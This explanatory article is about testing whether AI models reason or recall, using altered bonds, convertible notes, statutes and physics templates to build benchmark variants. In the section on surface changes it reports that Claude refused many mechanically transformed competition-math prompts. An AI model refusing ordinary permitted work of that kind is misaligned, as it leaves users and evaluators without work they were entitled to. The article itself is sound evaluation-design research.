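# Using altered contracts, statutes and scientific laws to tell reasoning from recall in AI models

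## What the test is meant to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text across enormous collections of writing, which include many of the statutes, standard contracts and physics textbooks that people later ask them about. When a model correctly answers a question about a well-known contract, it may have worked out the answer from the wording in the question, or it may have reproduced something from training. Researchers try to tell which by altering the text so that the familiar answer becomes wrong and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

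A two-year bond with a face value of $1,000 pays 5% interest a year and repays the $1,000 at the end. For an investor who wants a return of 5% a year, discounting each payment at 5% gives a value of 50/1.05 + 1,050/1.05² = $1,000. But finance textbooks repeat that a bond is worth its face value whenever its interest rate equals the return the investor requires, so a model can recall this rule and answer "$1,000" without discounting anything. Both methods give the right answer, so a hundred more questions about bonds with matching rates wouldn't show which one the model used.

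The bond is an *instrument*, a text or formula that determines an outcome given the facts. Loan agreements, tax sections and physical laws are instruments too. The textbook version is the *original*, and a deliberately altered version is a *variant*. If a variant pays no interest in the second year, $1,000 becomes the *default answer*, which is correct for the original but wrong for the variant. A model that still answers $1,000 is showing *recall*, which means producing an answer or a usual method from training memory regardless of the wording it was given.

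*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how memorizing and reasoning models should respond differently to an edit. When a small edit changes the meaning, a memorizing model should give the same answer as before, while a reasoning model should change its answer. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should not affect the reasoning model, but it may cause the memorizing model to make a mistake.

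### Three things a model might be doing

The test needs to separate three behaviours that all give the same figure on the original bond: repeating a stored answer, running a familiar method on new inputs, and following whatever rule the text contains. Dividing them only into memory and reasoning is too coarse, because a model can calculate while ignoring the text.

| What the model does | Original bond | Investor wants 6% | Investor wants 6%, and no interest in the final year |
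|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored answer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Runs the familiar method | $1,000 | $981.67 | $981.67 |
| Follows the text | $1,000 | $981.67 | $937.17 |

Changing a number shows whether a model is repeating a stored answer. The test must change the term itself to show whether the model is following the text or applying a familiar method. A model that answers $981.67 for the last bond has correctly discounted two interest payments and the face value, but for a different contract from the one in the prompt.

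Stored answers explain few of the errors that recent models make. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones, keeping the structure of each passage and its questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models they tested, scored 95.67% on the real passages and 92.30% on the invented ones, a *familiarity gap* (accuracy on originals minus accuracy on variants) of 3.37 points. Yet across the nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented passages matched the answer for the real passage. Familiar material helped the models in some way that had little to do with copying answers, and Tighidet and colleagues leave open what that way is.

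Much of the argument about AI reasoning is about whether applying a familiar method counts as reasoning. An accountant who discounts cash flows by a procedure learned at university is reasoning by any ordinary standard, so it seems odd to deny the word to a model that does the same. There is some direct evidence that a model using a method is not just retrieving a stored answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' responses to factual questions and simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it existed elsewhere in the sample. The documents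 that influenced those responses tended to demonstrate a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding a slope, and a document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others. The finding may not carry over to hard problems, because the mathematics was easy and Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

In the summer of 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether AI models reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati called what the models do "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whose model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May, rejected earlier critical results as artefacts of obsolete models and thought it more productive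 to discuss what the systems can do. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, wanted a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". Linzen's position is the one a test can use, because researchers can check whether a model applied the rule in the text without first agreeing on what "reasoning" means.

### The origin of the method

*The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (Mitchell, 2024) uses addition to illustrate what abstract reasoning should allow. Someone who can add in base 10 and knows about other number bases can quickly learn to add in any of them. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had turned the same idea into an experiment a year earlier. The models it tested have long been superseded and its scores are out of date, but its design is still in use.

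Wu and colleagues wrote a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>*: *X* → *Y* that maps an input *x* to an output *y* under a "world" *w*, meaning the conditions that usually go unstated. For addition, *w* includes the assumption of base 10. They varied *w*, whereas an ordinary test varies *x*. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the usual 89. Their 11 tasks included evaluating programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, drawing logical conclusions from premises that are false in the real world, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, fingering chords on a retuned guitar, and playing the card game SET with one rule inverted.

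A model could fail such a task because it never picked up the altered condition. The experiment therefore included a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the change. For base 9, the check asked which number follows a given one; for chess, it asked where the knights and bishops start. A model that passes the check but fails the task has picked up the new rule but can't apply it to the harder task. The scores below are for GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

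| Task | Usual condition | Altered condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 10 and base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical deduction, true and false premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| SET, usual and inverted rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Legality of chess openings, usual and swapped pieces | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered condition but clearly worse than under the usual one. Chess was a borderline case, since half the openings were legal and guessing would score 50%. The drop was smaller when the altered condition was more familiar. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are both common in computing, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Including sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised the base 9 score to 88.4%, still below the 99.9% for base 10.

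Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some transferable skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions, and that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did well on the usual tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones, which pure recitation would not produce. Other work found similar mixtures. Mitchell describes an experiment by Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy on ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, as expected from error-prone step-by-step work, but it jumped at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that performance declined steadily as relevant training examples became sparser.

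Recall may not explain the whole 2023 gap. Base-11 addition has an extra digit, so some of the drop may come from the added difficulty, as Wu and colleagues concede. They also ran no human comparison and only assumed, plausibly, that people given enough time would cope with the altered rules. By contrast, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) uses altered tasks to argue that models can reason by analogy.

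The word "counterfactual", which much of this literature uses for altered tasks, also overstates what the tasks test. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that switching to base 9 merely sets a condition. A counterfactual in the strict sense ("what would have happened if...") requires inferring some hidden fact from what did happen, and base-9 addition has no hidden fact to infer. This matters little for contracts and statutes, where the test is whether a model can apply a term stated in the text.

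### Memorization, comprehension and contamination

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, among memorization, comprehension and reasoning. *Memorization* is reproducing a previously seen string of text almost exactly, and it typically works only when the wording has changed little. *Comprehension* is association that still works when the text is paraphrased but needs no chain of steps. The paper's example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are, which can be answered from the link between "people" and "populated areas" alone. *Reasoning* is a search through intermediate concepts, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far.

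These definitions do not correspond neatly to the three behaviours in the bond table. The maxim that a bond with matching rates is worth its face value survives any paraphrase, so it would count as comprehension, yet a model that applies it to an altered bond is showing recall. Discounting might be comprehension or reasoning, depending on how many such exercises the model has seen. Following the text need not involve search, since crossing out one interest payment takes a single step, and a model could search at length and adaptively under the wrong rule. An altered instrument tests whether a model follows the text, which is separate from how much computation it does.

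Nwadike and colleagues argue that final answers are weak evidence, because different processes can produce the same one, and they want evaluators to examine the written steps instead. But the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Nwadike and colleagues know this objection and treat the faithfulness of the steps as something to measure and improve. With altered contracts, statutes and scientific laws, the tester can instead pick questions on which reasoning and recall give different answers, so that the final answer helps show which one the model used.

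*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Mitchell's *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2023) reports that Horace He, a student at Cornell, found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems published before its training data ended and none of 10 published afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of contamination. In *test-data contamination*, the training data contains the test questions or near copies, so the model can answer from memory. In *task contamination*, it contains the benchmark's practice examples. A model that has seen 10,000 school word problems may solve the next one out of habit, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason.

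Developers try to remove test questions from training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes this as a search for passages that closely match a test item, and notes the need to tell copied test text apart from the source material the test draws on. In law and finance, that source material includes famous tax sections and standard loan forms, which models are properly trained on and no sensible filter would remove. A model may be able to answer a new question about a famous section from memory, so altered instruments would still be needed even if all test questions were removed from the training data.

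### Where the distinction matters in practice

A lawyer reading a standard loan agreement, or an analyst reading a bond prospectus, mostly knows what it provides. The work is in finding departures from the familiar text, such as a clause that one side negotiated, a statutory section that the legislature amended last year, or a covenant without its usual exception. Readers rely on the model most for these departures, and recall does the most damage there, because an experienced reader expects the default answer and sees no reason to question it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations that fail to separate memorization from generalization may overstate what systems can safely do once in use.

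Databases pose the same problem. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, observe that the values in a table may be private, recently updated or hypothetical, so the table has to override public knowledge. They altered facts in a football database, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' dates of birth, and asked models matched questions about the real and altered versions. The familiarity gap is the drop in accuracy from the real version to the altered one. GPT-5.4-Mini had no gap on questions that required reading one row of one table. The gap was 10.13 percentage points when it had to connect several tables, and 18.92 points when it also had to filter, compare or put events in order. On these hardest questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy fell less, from 94.59% to 89.19%.

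Both are small commercial models, and the prompt did not ask for step-by-step work, so larger models with time to reason may well do better. The pattern is still a problem for anyone reviewing contracts, because a user who checks a model by asking it to read back the unusual clause could get a correct answer, then a wrong one when a calculation depends on that clause.

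## Choosing what to change in the original

A tester can reword a contract, statute or scientific law, change one of its numbers or rules, add something irrelevant to it, or replace it with an invented one. Some of these changes leave the familiar answer correct, so a model that ignores the text will still pass.

Startups often borrow from their first investors on a *convertible note*, a loan that turns into shares when the company next raises money. Suppose an investor lends $500,000 at 8% simple interest. After two years the company owes $580,000, all of which converts. New investors now value the company at $10 million before their investment. It has 5 million shares, so they pay $2.00 per share.

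The early investor took more risk, so they pay less per share. The note gives a 20% discount on the new share price, bringing it to $1.60. It also has a *valuation cap* of $5 million, which lets the investor convert as if the company were worth only that much, at $5,000,000 / 5,000,000 shares = $1.00 a share. The note converts at the lower of the two prices, into $580,000 / $1.00 = 580,000 shares.

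When a convertible investment has both a cap and a discount, the market custom is to convert at the lower of the two resulting prices. According to DLA Piper's *Understanding convertible securities* (2025), investors who have both often get whichever yields more shares. SPZ Legal's *Important Terms in Convertible Notes and SAFEs* describes the lower price as the rule in most convertible investments and 20% as a common discount. A model trained on guides like these is likely to predict "lower" even without the contract's text.

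The table below treats the note as a famous textbook example whose answer a model might have memorized. Each figure is a number of shares.

| Change to the note | Repeats a stored answer | Runs the familiar method | Follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580,000 | 580,000 | 580,000 |
| Surface: new names for the parties | 580,000 | 580,000 | 580,000 |
| Value: cap raised to $6 million | 580,000 | 483,333 | 483,333 |
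| Rule: "higher" replaces "lower" | 580,000 | 580,000 | 362,500 |
| Value and rule together | 580,000 | 483,333 | 362,500 |
| Distractor: a repaid note had a $4 million cap | 580,000 | 580,000 | 580,000 |
| Invented instrument | No prediction | No prediction | 464,000 |

Because the cap price is $1.00, 580,000 is also the debt in dollars, so a model that skipped the division would still get that number by accident. A real test item should use a different cap price.

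### Rewording and renaming

A *surface change* alters names or wording and should leave the reasoning the same. Renaming the company and the lender doesn't change the correct answer of 580,000 shares, and a model would give that answer under any of the three behaviours unless its memory depends on the exact wording. A correct answer is therefore almost no evidence of how the model reached it.

Surface changes take little work because the correct answer stays the same. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) took about fifteen minutes to rename the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. They tried descriptive words, unrelated nouns, random letters and misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for a volume. The strongest kind of renaming lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 percentage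 points across 18 models.

Paraphrasing had even less effect in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Ran and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each of 436 atmospheric science problems from textbooks and tested nine models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. None of the 16 configurations showed a statistically significant change. The largest shift, for DeepSeek-V4-pro, was 3.7 points in favour of the paraphrases. Ran and colleagues attribute it to the textbook prose being messier than the paraphrases.

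Mechanical changes to the text can make results harder to interpret. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 such changes to problems from the AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Frontier models' accuracy mostly held up, but open-weight models (those anyone can download) had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. Some of those failures came from how the models split text into pieces, which has nothing to do with remembering the problem. Claude refused many of the transformed prompts, and a tester who marked the refusals as wrong answers would confuse refusing a problem with failing to solve it.

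Surface changes are most useful as a baseline. If renaming the parties lowers a model's score by two points and changing a rule lowers it by twenty, rewriting the text can't by itself account for the larger drop.

Renaming also leaves general knowledge available to the model. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates this knowledge, such as arithmetic or physical laws, from facts tied to a named entity, such as where Geoffrey Hinton works. New names remove only the advantage of knowing the entity. A model given an unfamiliar lender's name can still recognise a convertible note and recall how such notes usually convert.

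Testers also have to check that a rewording keeps the original meaning. Ran and colleagues deliberately changed "east wind" to "eastward wind" in a problem where the air gets warmer towards the east. An east wind blows *from* the east and brings warmth, whereas an eastward wind blows *towards* the east and brings cold, so the sign of the answer flips. In 8 of 27 runs, the models kept the old sign. A tester who made the same edit thinking it was a paraphrase would have marked the correct answers wrong.

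### Changing a number

A *value change* alters a number in a way that changes the answer but not the method. With a $6 million cap, the cap price becomes $1.20 and the note converts into 483,333 shares. As with the bond, this reveals when a model is repeating a stored answer, but not when it is applying the usual method out of habit, because the usual calculation gives 483,333 whether or not the model has read the word "lower".

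Changing numbers is attractive mainly because a tester can write the calculation once as a program and generate hundreds of variants with their answers. The program must check that each answer differs from the original, though. Raising the discount on the note from 20% to 25% cuts the discount price to $1.50, but the note still converts at the lower cap price of $1.00, so the answer is still 580,000. A tester who counts every 580,000 as recall will misclassify a model that read the new discount and calculated correctly.

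*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports a number test in which about a tenth of the edits had this fault. The test used 250 school mathematics problems, each in 11 languages, and three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers first made the models answer with no visible reasoning and kept the questions that a model got right in at least one of ten attempts. To find out whether those answers came from memory or from calculation inside the network, the researchers either raised one number in each question, usually by 1 or 2, or paraphrased the question without changing its numbers.

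The results below are for English. A question counts if any one of ten attempts produced the answer in question.

| Model | Number edited: old answer, no visible reasoning | Number edited: old answer, with reasoning | Paraphrased: correct, no visible reasoning | Paraphrased: correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
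| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Across all 11 languages, the models gave the old answer to 27% to 52% of the edited questions when they answered immediately, and to 12% to 32% when they could reason first. The two highest figures came from the smallest model in Swahili and Japanese. The paper concludes that the models had memorized some answers but worked out most.

The memorization figures are probably too high, because the old answer is more likely to appear in ten attempts than in one, and because it was still correct for some edited questions. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which the researchers used as a check, gave its original answer again on 7% to 10% of the English edits in a single attempt.

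But the evidence that the models recalculated is also weaker than it looks. For the edited questions, the researchers counted how often the old answer came back, not how often the new answer was right, so a model that guessed wildly would pass as one that had recalculated. For the paraphrased questions, they selected only those the model had answered correctly at least once, and a model that was right once in ten attempts may well fail the next ten even if the wording stays the same. The results include no second run of the unaltered questions, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the paraphrasing.

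Stronger models seldom return old answers when they are free to work the problem out. Ran and colleagues made 1,730 variants of 346 problems by changing the numbers, and no configuration lost a significant amount of accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of under about two points. Only 1.7% of the 10,430 wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem. On one problem, however, twelve of the sixteen configurations gave the original answer, 680.5, instead of the correct new answer, 741.3.

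A tester can also keep the method and change much more than a number. In a second set of variants, Hao and colleagues gave each Putnam problem a new setting and a new answer but kept the plan of the proof. The median loss was 10.3 points, about five times the loss from renaming, and it was no smaller for the strongest models. It is unclear how much of this loss comes from reliance on the familiar version, because the new problems may be harder. In the paper's example, a buoy made of two cones becomes a single cone. The original answer is the ratio (2/5)√5, while the new one is the root of a cubic equation and takes harder algebra to find.

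### Changing the rule

A *rule change* alters the operative term or law itself, so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. If "higher" replaces "lower" in the note, the note converts at $1.60 into 362,500 shares. A model that recalls a stored answer or follows market custom gives 580,000. The change adds no steps, because both versions require the model to work out two prices, compare them and divide. A model that can solve the original has the skills to solve the variant, so a failure on the variant is hard to attribute to difficulty.

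Swapping the word alone can't show whether the model recalled the answer or the method, because both give 580,000. Raising the cap to $6 million at the same time separates them. Recalling the answer still gives 580,000, while applying the customary method gives 483,333 and following the edited contract gives 362,500. This takes a second edit, so it makes sense to run the word swap on its own as well.

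Other rule changes to the same note would be much less clean. DLA Piper distinguishes a *pre-money* cap, which leaves convertible notes out of the share count, from a *post-money* cap, which includes them. If the note switches to a post-money cap, the price depends on how many shares the note becomes, and that number depends on the price. Writing *p* for the price:

*p* = 5,000,000 / (5,000,000 + 580,000/*p*)

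This gives *p* = $0.884 and about 656,109 shares. A model that answers 580,000 may have ignored the new definition, or it may have noticed it but failed to set up the equation. To tell which happened, the tester would need a matched control, an equally hard item that the model is unlikely to have seen.

Ran and colleagues came close to directly comparing rule changes with value changes. Besides changing numbers and paraphrasing problems, they wrote 67 "traps", each of which altered one condition so that the standard method for the original problem no longer worked. For each one, they recorded in advance the wrong answer that the standard method would give. These edits changed the situation but not the laws of physics, so a model could still have learned the right method in training.

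They then counted how often each model failed a trap after solving the original problem. The rate was 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, 21% for DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning, and 36% for the small Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning. None of these configurations had lost significant accuracy on new numbers or new wording, so a tester who used only those changes would have missed the weaker models' problem.

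The strongest models had a failure rate of only 3%, which is little support for Ran and colleagues' claim that even frontier models are weak when a condition rules out the familiar method. They do point out that the traps favour the top models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 and they kept a trap only if a frontier model could solve it.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) show more clearly, in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, how models can follow habit instead of a stated condition. They altered well-known puzzles and competition problems and read the models' reasoning. In one puzzle, the rabbits of the Fibonacci problem became "permanently infertile", so their number should never grow. A model reinterpreted this as temporary infertility and produced the Fibonacci sequence anyway. Another prompt included a warning that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model treated the warning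 as a typo.

Jang and colleagues suspected that training models to reason at length made this worse. On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49% and its non-reasoning counterpart 59%, counting only attempts in which the model had registered the new condition. But the margins of error overlap, and in the newer tests by Ran and colleagues, turning on reasoning reduced trap failures in every model they compared, from 21% to 6% for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

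A lawyer who found "higher" in a convertible note might reasonably suspect a drafting error, because the word removes most of the cap's value, and a model might too. A model that answers 580,000 and adds that the clause looks like an error has read the clause. The variant should therefore make clear that the parties meant what they wrote.

It also helps to ask the model separately which of the two prices applies. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat identifying a change and working out its consequences as separate tasks in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, and a model can do one without the other. If the model correctly names the higher price but still answers 580,000, that points to a failure in applying the rule. The separate question therefore makes the default-answer rate, the share of answers that match the default, easier to interpret.

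The main drawback of changing rules is the labour involved. Jang and colleagues had a model generate 450 altered AIME problems and kept 34, after discarding those that were contradictory, had no solution, or had the same answer as before. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a faster pipeline in which a model identifies the central rule of a problem, invents a contrary one, rewrites the problem and writes the solution. But if that model mistakenly applies the familiar rule in its solution, the answer key will contain the error.

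Testers must also decide whether to reveal the new rule. *MatheMagic* (2025) includes altered arithmetic, such as problems in which the digits 1 and 2 are swapped. It sometimes states the rule and sometimes leaves the model to infer it from examples. For contracts and statutes, stating the rule is the natural choice, since the reader always has the text.

### Adding a distractor

A *distractor* is added information that should not affect the answer. Suppose the contract file mentions that an earlier investor, whom the company has since repaid, held a note with a $4 million cap. The correct answer is still 580,000 shares. A model that uses this cap by mistake gets a price of $0.80 and 725,000 shares.

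Distractors suit contracts, which are full of clauses that don't bear on the question. But distractors are a poor test of recall, because they can only mislead a model that reads the text. A model that repeats a stored answer ignores the added clause and scores perfectly.

Distractors lower scores most when they resemble the relevant facts. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 when they added a random document, and to 48.0 when they added text written to resemble the question. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the task. The look-alike text lowered the model's score by only 4.5 points on AIME problems, but from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Contract review is closer to the second task. The study tested 2025 models and used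 whole documents and chat histories as distractors, so its figures are a poor guide to how one stray clause would affect a current model.

*DAGGER* (2026) covers the single-sentence case in Bangla mathematics problems. The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to a related person or thing. The repaid investor's cap is this kind of quantity. Small models trained to reason still lost 14 to 20 points, while using about five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) as ordinary models.

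Testers need some knowledge of a technical field to be sure that a fact is irrelevant. For example, a tester might add "The company has set aside 500,000 shares for future employees" as a distractor and change the right answer without noticing. DLA Piper notes that the share count behind a cap typically includes shares reserved under an employee plan. On that definition, the company has 5.5 million shares, the cap price falls to about $0.91, and the note converts into 638,000 shares.

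### Inventing the instrument

The most drastic option is to make up the whole thing. Suppose a "corvane" of $500,000 grows by $40,000 a year and converts into shares at the average of the prices paid by the founders and the new investors. If the founders paid $0.50 and the new investors pay $2.00, the average is $1.25, and after two years the corvane becomes 464,000 shares. No model has a stored answer for corvanes, and no market custom exists for them. Tests that use invented statutes rely on the same reasoning.

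A correct answer is good evidence that the model followed the text. A wrong answer is hard to interpret because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the steps may have been too difficult or the model may have lacked the background knowledge it normally relies on. The tester also has no default answer to compare it with. If a model answers 580,000 for the altered convertible note, the tester can recognise that as the default answer, but a wrong number for the corvane could have many causes.

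Gu and colleagues generated thousands of linked documents about real people and places, and a parallel set with the same facts and sentence structure but invented names. They then asked matching questions about each set. Models did better on the questions about real people and places, even when they could consult the documents.

The convertible note allows a similar pairing. The tester keeps its terms but gives the note, the discount and the cap invented names, which the text defines. The calculation is the same, but the model no longer has familiar terms to remind it of the market custom, unless it recognizes the note. The tester then changes "lower" to "higher" in both versions. If a model converts the disguised note correctly but converts the ordinary one at the lower price, the error can't be due to the arithmetic and is probably due to habit.

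## Writing the variants and their correct answers

Testers can write each variant by hand, but most turn the original into a *template* by replacing some of the names, numbers or rules with slots. A program then fills the slots and works out the answers.

For example, American bankruptcy law lets people who file for bankruptcy keep some property from their creditors. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a provision that protects up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. If a debtor's car is worth $6,000 and no other exemption applies, creditors can reach $1,550. Suppose a tester rewrites the provision to protect the whole car if it is worth $4,450 or less, and none of it otherwise. Creditors can then reach all $6,000, and $1,550 becomes the default answer.

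### Building a template

The first step is to mark the slots, which here are the car's value, the dollar limit and the rule that connects them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this for 100 school mathematics problems. They checked automatically that no original values remained in the template, since a leftover number could contradict a new one.

The next step is to constrain what can go into the slots. Mirzadeh and colleagues often required one number to be divisible by another, so that counts of things like children came out whole. They also kept numbers close to the original range, to test reasoning rather than long arithmetic. Longer texts need more constraints. For their invented Wikipedia passages, Tighidet and colleagues required casualties to add up to the stated total and dates to stay in order, and used a solver to find numbers that met all the conditions.

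Some draws also leave the default answer correct, as raising the discount on the convertible note did.

| Car's value | Limit | Creditors can reach: original rule | Creditors can reach: altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $4,450 | $1,550 | $6,000 |
| $6,000 | $5,200 | $800 | $6,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,450 | $0 | $0 |
| $8,900 | $4,450 | $4,450 | $8,900 |

The third row is useless because both rules protect the whole car. The fourth is risky because the default answer equals the limit, so a model that copied the limit from the text would appear to be recalling the old rule. The generator should reject both draws.

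The program then draws values and computes the answer. It should also compute and save the default answer, so that the tester can later recognise it among the errors. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) packages the template, the generator of values and the answer program together. Before using the program, it runs it on the original's values to check that it returns the known answer.

That check works less well for rule changes, because nobody has published an answer for the altered rule. When Cheng and colleagues had experts solve a sample of competition problems, the experts accepted all 209 new variants that kept the original calculation. Of 2,299 variants with a changed calculation, they accepted 75.4% at first and 95.1% after repairs. The rejected variants had faults that running the code could not reveal: programs that mishandled boundary cases, ambiguous wording, and values that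 made the problem trivial. The code for the car provision could easily mishandle a boundary case. If the text reads "worth less than $4,450" and the code tests for "$4,450 or less", the answer is wrong for a car worth exactly $4,450.

Making the rule itself a slot in the template restores part of the check. When the slot holds the original rule, the program must still return $1,550, so reviewers can concentrate on the new branch. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten samples from each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. For a rule change, such a question is worth rechecking but not removing automatically, since a variant that nearly every model gets wrong may be the kind the test is meant to find.

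### Why code should compute the answer

When one program fills in the question and computes the answer from the same values, the two stay consistent. The answer also doesn't depend on a language model, which might apply the familiar rule instead of the altered one.

A language model can still write the program. In the work by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote the templates and code, which cost about $100 for 1,319 school problems and $11 for each competition problem. But people can read the code, run it on a case they have solved themselves and fix it once. A mistake in a template affects every variant made from it, so each template needs much more careful checking than a single handwritten question.

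### Templates that change the governing equation

Writing variants and their correct answers can take a lot of work in a technical field. *ENGTRACE*, an engineering benchmark by Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), has 150 templates written by experts, 30 for each of five branches. The team later revised the benchmark and ran it on 2026 models. FinChain takes a similar approach in finance.

Random numbers would often describe impossible machines, so the templates take physical constants and material properties from handbooks and standard databases. When a template picks a metal, it takes all the metal's properties from the same table entry, because no real metal has the stiffness of steel and the density of aluminium. A template about a liquid film flowing down a surface redraws its values until the flow is slow and smooth enough for its equation to apply. A queueing template keeps customers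 arriving more slowly than the servers can handle them, because otherwise the queue would grow forever and have no average length.

The slots can also change which equation applies. In one template, a mass *m* hangs from two springs with stiffnesses *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, and the model must find the natural frequency, √(*k*/*m*), where *k* is the stiffness of the pair. If the springs are in parallel (side by side), they share the load and *k* = *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>. If they are in series (end to end), *k* = *k*<sub>1</sub>*k*<sub>2</sub>/(*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>). For a 20 kg mass and springs of 3,000 and 6,000 newtons per metre, the parallel pair has a stiffness of 9,000 newtons per metre and a frequency of 21.2 radians per second. The series pair has a stiffness of 2,000 and a frequency of 10, but a model that adds the stiffnesses by default answers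 21.2 for both pairs.

In 92 of the 150 templates, the variants need at least two different lines of calculation. This is close to a rule change, but both spring formulas are standard in textbooks on vibrations. The spring template therefore tests whether a model picks the known method the text calls for, and a model could pass without being able to follow a law it had never seen.

Gull and colleagues checked the templates in three ways. Software ran each one 500 times and recomputed every printed calculation. Three language models then reviewed the code and sample problems, and approved 147 templates after revisions. Finally, three human experts per branch solved a problem from each template by hand before seeing its answer. A majority of the experts rejected 15 of the 147. Gull and colleagues had also hidden four faulty templates in each expert's set, and every expert caught all four, which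 makes their approvals easier to trust.

Getting unanimous approval for every template took six rounds. One problem was rejected late because, although its arithmetic was correct, it compressed organic compounds at temperatures above those at which they decompose. Checking on this scale also takes a lot of time outside engineering. Tighidet and colleagues spent about two hours on each document.

In another experiment, Gull and colleagues took 60 correct solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any number. Four models acting as judges marked at most about a third of the misstatements as errors. A model's approval is therefore weak evidence that an altered rule is stated correctly. Its objections can still be useful, since 34 of the 45 claims in the reviewing models' explanations proved correct.

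### Testing for memorized wording

All the variants from one template share its phrasing, so a model might recognise a problem by its wording and reproduce a memorised method. Gull and colleagues tested this by having another language model, Mistral Large 3, paraphrase 450 problems, three from each template. A script checked that each paraphrase kept every number, unit and symbol, and 314 passed. Experts then rejected 39 of those, mostly because the paraphrase had dropped or altered a qualifier that affected the physics or the quantity asked for. That left 275 problems from 114 templates.

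Accuracy did not change significantly on the paraphrases for any of the eleven models. For nine of them, the data rule out an average change of more than about five percentage points in either direction. The estimates for the other two, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-20b, are too imprecise to rule that out.

So memorized wording can't explain much of the nine models' success on these 114 templates. Memorized methods could still explain it, because the paraphrases kept the same numbers and structure. The test also provides little evidence about the other 36 templates, most of which contained so many formulas that the paraphrasing model couldn't reword them without damage.

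### Rules, exceptions and priorities

Legal rules seldom reduce to one formula, because they have exceptions that can conflict. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) therefore starts from a small symbolic world of facts, rules, priorities among the rules, and a question. A solver program finds the rules whose conditions hold, identifies conflicts, applies the priorities, and returns the verdict and the rule that decided it. The English text is only the prompt, so awkward wording can mislead a model without changing the answer key.

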